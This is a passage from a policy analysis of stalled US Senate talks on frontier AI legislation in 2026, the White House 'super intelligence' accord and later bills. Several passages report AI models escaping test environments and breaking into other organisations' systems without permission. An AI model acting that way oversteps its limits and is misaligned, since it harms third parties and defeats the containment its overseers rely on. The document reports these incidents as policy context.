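Some people on each side would still refuse. ARI and its allies wanted states to remain free to go further than Congress, and any federal ceiling would prevent that, however good the federal rules were. Bullock's prediction that most safety advocates would eventually agree therefore seems somewhat optimistic. A three-year expiry date, as in the June draft, might persuade a few of them. Trade groups that dislike state rules on hiring or chatbots would gain nothing from an override limited to frontier safety.

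Under the clause, someone would also have to decide when a federal rule was "in operation" and whether it was as strict as the state rule. If the commerce secretary decided, an administration that wanted to end state laws could certify a weak federal programme on its first day. Congress could reduce that risk by writing observable conditions into the law, such as a completed first round of audits, and by letting states challenge the decision in court.

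## How the talks stalled and what the companies did next

Negotiators need weeks to settle wording like that, and by mid-September Congress had few left. As of 21 July, the House and Senate had 33 shared working days left in the year, according to Duball (2026), writing for the privacy association IAPP. The House planned to recess from around 18 September until early November, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to postpone the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards.

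*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described three rival Senate proposals, from Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley, none with a timetable for a vote.

Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to require an AI "kill switch" that companies, not the government, would control. He planned to ask for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill at once if no senator objects. He told Everett and Gold that nothing else was doable soon, and that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the lame duck, the session between an election and the start of the new Congress.

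### The standstill

The Senate stayed in Washington until the end of September, which gave Klobuchar two more weeks to look for Democratic co-sponsors. She was reportedly courting two, including Coons. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer he had signed a letter from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand that complained of the administration's "unpredictable approach" to overseeing frontier AI and cited the June export controls. He might well want a statute, therefore, but he would also have reason to scrutinize one that let the commerce secretary decide, case by case, what "reasonable" meant.

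On 29 September, Everett and Gold reported that the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said any markup would have to wait until the lame-duck session, and added, "I'm frustrated by that."

Thune met Amodei in his Senate office on the evening of 28 September, according to Nichols (2026), in *GOP's lost week*, and said two days later that senators were still discussing a framework to "codify some safety protections". But Kight, in the same Axios newsletter, listed AI guardrails among the things the Senate might get to in November, while it had to fund the government, renew a surveillance power, and pass the annual defence bill and a farm bill.

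Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the bill still appeared to be a long way from a deal by 9 October. The senators do not seem to have published or introduced a text by early December. Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills before Congress on 4 December, and the Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune bill was not among them. The newsletter's writers could have missed a text, but they had followed this bill in October and would probably have noticed one.

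### Why the talks stalled

Two of the three negotiators, Cruz and Thune, blamed the lack of agreement between the parties. Cruz said so on 29 September, and Thune had told Axios the week before that Democrats wanted compulsory testing and rulemaking authority. Gold had reported on 11 September that senators disagreed over how far to go. This is the best-sourced explanation because both negotiators gave it on the record. However, both are Republicans, and "we don't have bipartisan agreement" also implies that Democrats would not sign.

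Roll Call gave more weight to Trump's opposition to regulation. According to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*, he cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI in May because he disliked the text, and told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". He signed a voluntary version in June without a ceremony.

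Trump's view made a compromise less valuable, because Democrats would have had to accept weaker testing than they wanted and give up some state laws for a bill he might veto. It doesn't explain why the talks stalled when they did, since he held it throughout and the senators negotiated anyway.

The election helps explain the timing. Semafor reported in June that a broad group of Democrats would rather wait until after the election, when they could claim more ownership of the result, and that populist Republicans such as Hawley were reluctant to give AI companies anything that looked like a win. Neither group had much reason to help Klobuchar find votes in September.

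Punchbowl's sources blamed disagreements with Anthropic, according to Newsquawk's summary of the report. The report could be from July or October. July is more plausible, because Punchbowl's sources said senators were close to proposing a bill, while Hashim and Irwin described a bill far from agreement in October. If the report is from July, Anthropic's objections delayed an earlier version and can't have directly caused the September stall, though the company may have repeated them.

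Faisal (2026) later offered a fifth explanation in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, which was that committees were fighting over who should lead. Faisal cited a New York Times report that had also mentioned the slow pace of legislating. This may be true of AI bills in general, but it explains the Senate talks poorly, because the negotiators included the majority leader and the chair of the committee with the main claim to the subject.

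The dispute over the text was probably the immediate cause of the stall, and the election probably explains why neither side gave way. Company objections are the explanation with the least evidence. Nobody has reported that OpenAI's backing changed any votes either, which suggests that the companies influenced the outcome less than the attention they received in September implied.

### The White House accord

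On the day Semafor reported the standstill, Trump and six executives signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" was Trump's new name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use it the same day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang.

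The accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
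3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

In some respects the accord goes further than the Senate draft. As Thune described it, the draft let companies opt into testing before release, whereas the accord expects every signatory to have an outside auditor. The accord also covers models still in training, so its first layer would apply to an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had also disclosed a testing incident.

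The agreement is weak on enforcement. Mascellino writes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Neither Mascellino nor Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a penalty for ignoring it or a power to stop a release. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they would largely write the tests that their own auditors apply. Trump praised "tremendous self-policing", which sceptics in September had accused the Senate talks of allowing.

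The signatories and the administration disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as finished and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to the accord's text, it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to promote working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

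Republican senators were similarly divided. Thune called the accord "a step in the right direction" but wanted legislation too. John Hoeven of North Dakota told Axios that AI needed "the strength of statute and law and regulation", like any other industry. Rick Scott of Florida thought the companies ultimately had to do the right thing themselves. Kennedy said he trusted the companies "like a rest-stop bathroom", although he had wanted to leave the kill switch with them.

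Events at OpenAI soon showed that the internal layers depend on staff concerns reaching the board. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. By 9 October the company had fired three employees. Hashim and Irwin report that one of them said they believed the reason was "prioritizing safety" over OpenAI's near-term interests. That is one side of an employment dispute, but a board committee can act only on what staff tell it, and staff who fear for their jobs may tell it less. The accord's outside auditor is meant to guard against this, and would do so much better if it could publish its findings or report them to the government.

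### From voluntary promises to White House deadlines

The companies were working with the administration before the Senate talks stalled. Trump's June order called for a voluntary framework for frontier models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and sent edits in late July, according to a Politico report relayed by Fortune, and a White House official said "many more" companies were involved. In August the administration announced that it had finished the framework, but it did not release it. In October, two Democratic senators were still asking about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

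OpenAI and Anthropic were advising the executive branch on a private text while giving their views to Congress, and an arrangement with the White House was easier to get and change than legislation. It is therefore hard to treat support for the Senate talks as a company's main policy.

It also turned out to be less voluntary than it first looked. By 4 October Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. This White House deadline was not set by statute, but companies that remembered the June export controls had good reason to meet it.

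By December, Hashim and colleagues thought the administration was in effect already approving models before release. If they are right, Trump objected to legislation much more than to government control, and officials were exercising power over releases under standards that Congress had not written. That should worry people who feared executive power, including Thune and Anthropic.

### An antitrust exemption and an AI Safety Board

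Antitrust law complicates any promise by rival companies to set standards together. Competitors who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel, even if their motive is safety. This was probably the legal difficulty Amodei mentioned in his September essay.

Senators had tried to deal with this problem earlier in the year, before the public alarm. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that they had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. The word "sought" in the headline suggests the exemption had since run into trouble. The picture above the article shows Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, with the logo of Anthropic's Claude between them, which hints at who was interested but doesn't establish what any of them did.

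An exemption would help the companies do some of what they had promised. They could share the details of a dangerous capability, or agree that nobody would release a model of a certain kind until all of them had tested it. But an exemption could also protect an agreement that mainly kept out newer competitors, which is what Palihapitiya suspected Anthropic of wanting. Congress could limit that danger by exempting only agreements that a government agency had reviewed and published. Even so, an exemption is a poor substitute for the duties in the Senate draft, because it only permits cooperation and a company that preferred to race could still do so.

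Democrats tried to pass their own bill in the Senate. It would have created an AI Safety Board and given the government 45 days of access to a model before its release. Cruz blocked it. Belmore (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, that Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat behind the bill, would keep trying.

Trump's June order had suggested 30 days of government review, so the length of the wait in Warner's bill was not very new. The larger difference was presumably that the bill would have made the access compulsory. Cruz's objection doesn't show that he rejected every part of the bill, since he may have objected only to its skipping the committee he chairs. But he blocked a Democratic safety bill at about the time he was regretting the lack of bipartisan agreement on his own bill, which supports the view that the parties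 were far apart on the substance.

OpenAI might have found the bill easier to accept than its reputation suggests. Its blueprint already proposed mandatory government evaluation before release, with a deadline after which the developer could go ahead. A fixed 45-day period is close to that if the board could not extend it or block the release.

### After the Democrats won

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so the senators would have to reintroduce theirs. Thune will no longer be majority leader, and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. The obvious candidate to succeed Cruz is Cantwell, who wanted binding standards and audits before release.

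The election result changed who stood to gain from a quick deal. Hashim and Irwin reported that in October some Democrats feared Republicans would use the lame-duck session to push through a bill of their choosing, possibly the Thune and Klobuchar bill or the FRONTIER Act. After the election, a Democrat who thought the Senate draft too weak could get a better one by waiting a few weeks, while a company that wanted a moderate federal law had an incentive to move quickly. A month before the vote, Gold had found industry leaders preparing for a Democratic Congress.

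Democrats were soon planning for the new session. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the candidates for majority leader to put AI safety on their agenda for the first day, according to Faisal. Ruben Gallego of Arizona had already proposed a special Senate committee on AI that could subpoena company executives and their communications.

By 4 December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

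- **The revised FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues attribute the revision to Trahan, while Faisal credits both her and Obernolte.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Schiff, is a licensing law. A developer would need approval before it released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft from two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

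None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". In July, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had presented uniform national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to a summary Ripon Advance quoted.

Even with this shift, Trump can veto a bill. Overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, so Democrats would need many Republican votes, and only one Republican is on a discussion draft.

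### Whether the companies back the stronger bills

OpenAI's support for the Senate talks doesn't necessarily mean it supports these bills. The only clear endorsement was of part of an earlier text. In September, Lehane backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits, so Hashim and Irwin described the bill as partly endorsed. He did not back its power to block models. The companies' earlier statements allow some predictions about the rest.

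| Provision | Bill | OpenAI's earlier position | Anthropic's earlier position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | FRONTIER Act, July text | Backed this provision | Wanted independent evaluators; its October draft set no standards for them |
| Approval before release | MONITOR Act | CAISI should test models but not block them | Amodei cited aviation as a model; the October draft left the decision to a judge |
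| Evaluators inside companies | SAFE AI Act | Altman promised outside evaluators access | Amodei asked governments to require them |
| Limits on the pace of progress | SAFE AI Act | Lehane wanted shared standards for slowing or stopping | Amodei proposed speed limits in his second essay on pacing |
| Stronger state laws survive | All three | Congress should override state frontier safety laws | Keep them until a rigorous federal law passes; the October draft would have overridden them |

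The SAFE AI Act is the closest of the three to what Amodei was asking for by the end of November. If Anthropic opposed it, the company would have to explain why it was rejecting the embedded evaluators and speed limits that Amodei had endorsed in an essay. The MONITOR Act would be harder for Anthropic to support because it would give a Commerce Department official the kind of discretion that the company had spent six months trying to restrict. However, Amodei's comparison with aviation implies approval before release.

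OpenAI has more to object to, including prior approval, which Altman called "disastrous" in 2025. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would also test the company's stated opposition to blanket protection from lawsuits. This is particularly true because an OpenAI model broke into another company's servers in July, a clear example of an unintended action against a third party. The biggest problem for OpenAI is that these bills would leave it subject to both federal rules and stricter state rules, although its strategy of reverse federalism was meant to produce a single national standard.

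Nvidia is the easiest company to predict, since Huang had argued in September that AI needed no new laws. He signed the accord, but it created no new regulatory requirements. In the first days of December, members of Congress asked him hostile questions at a series of hearings. Hashim and colleagues expected those hearings to be the first of many.
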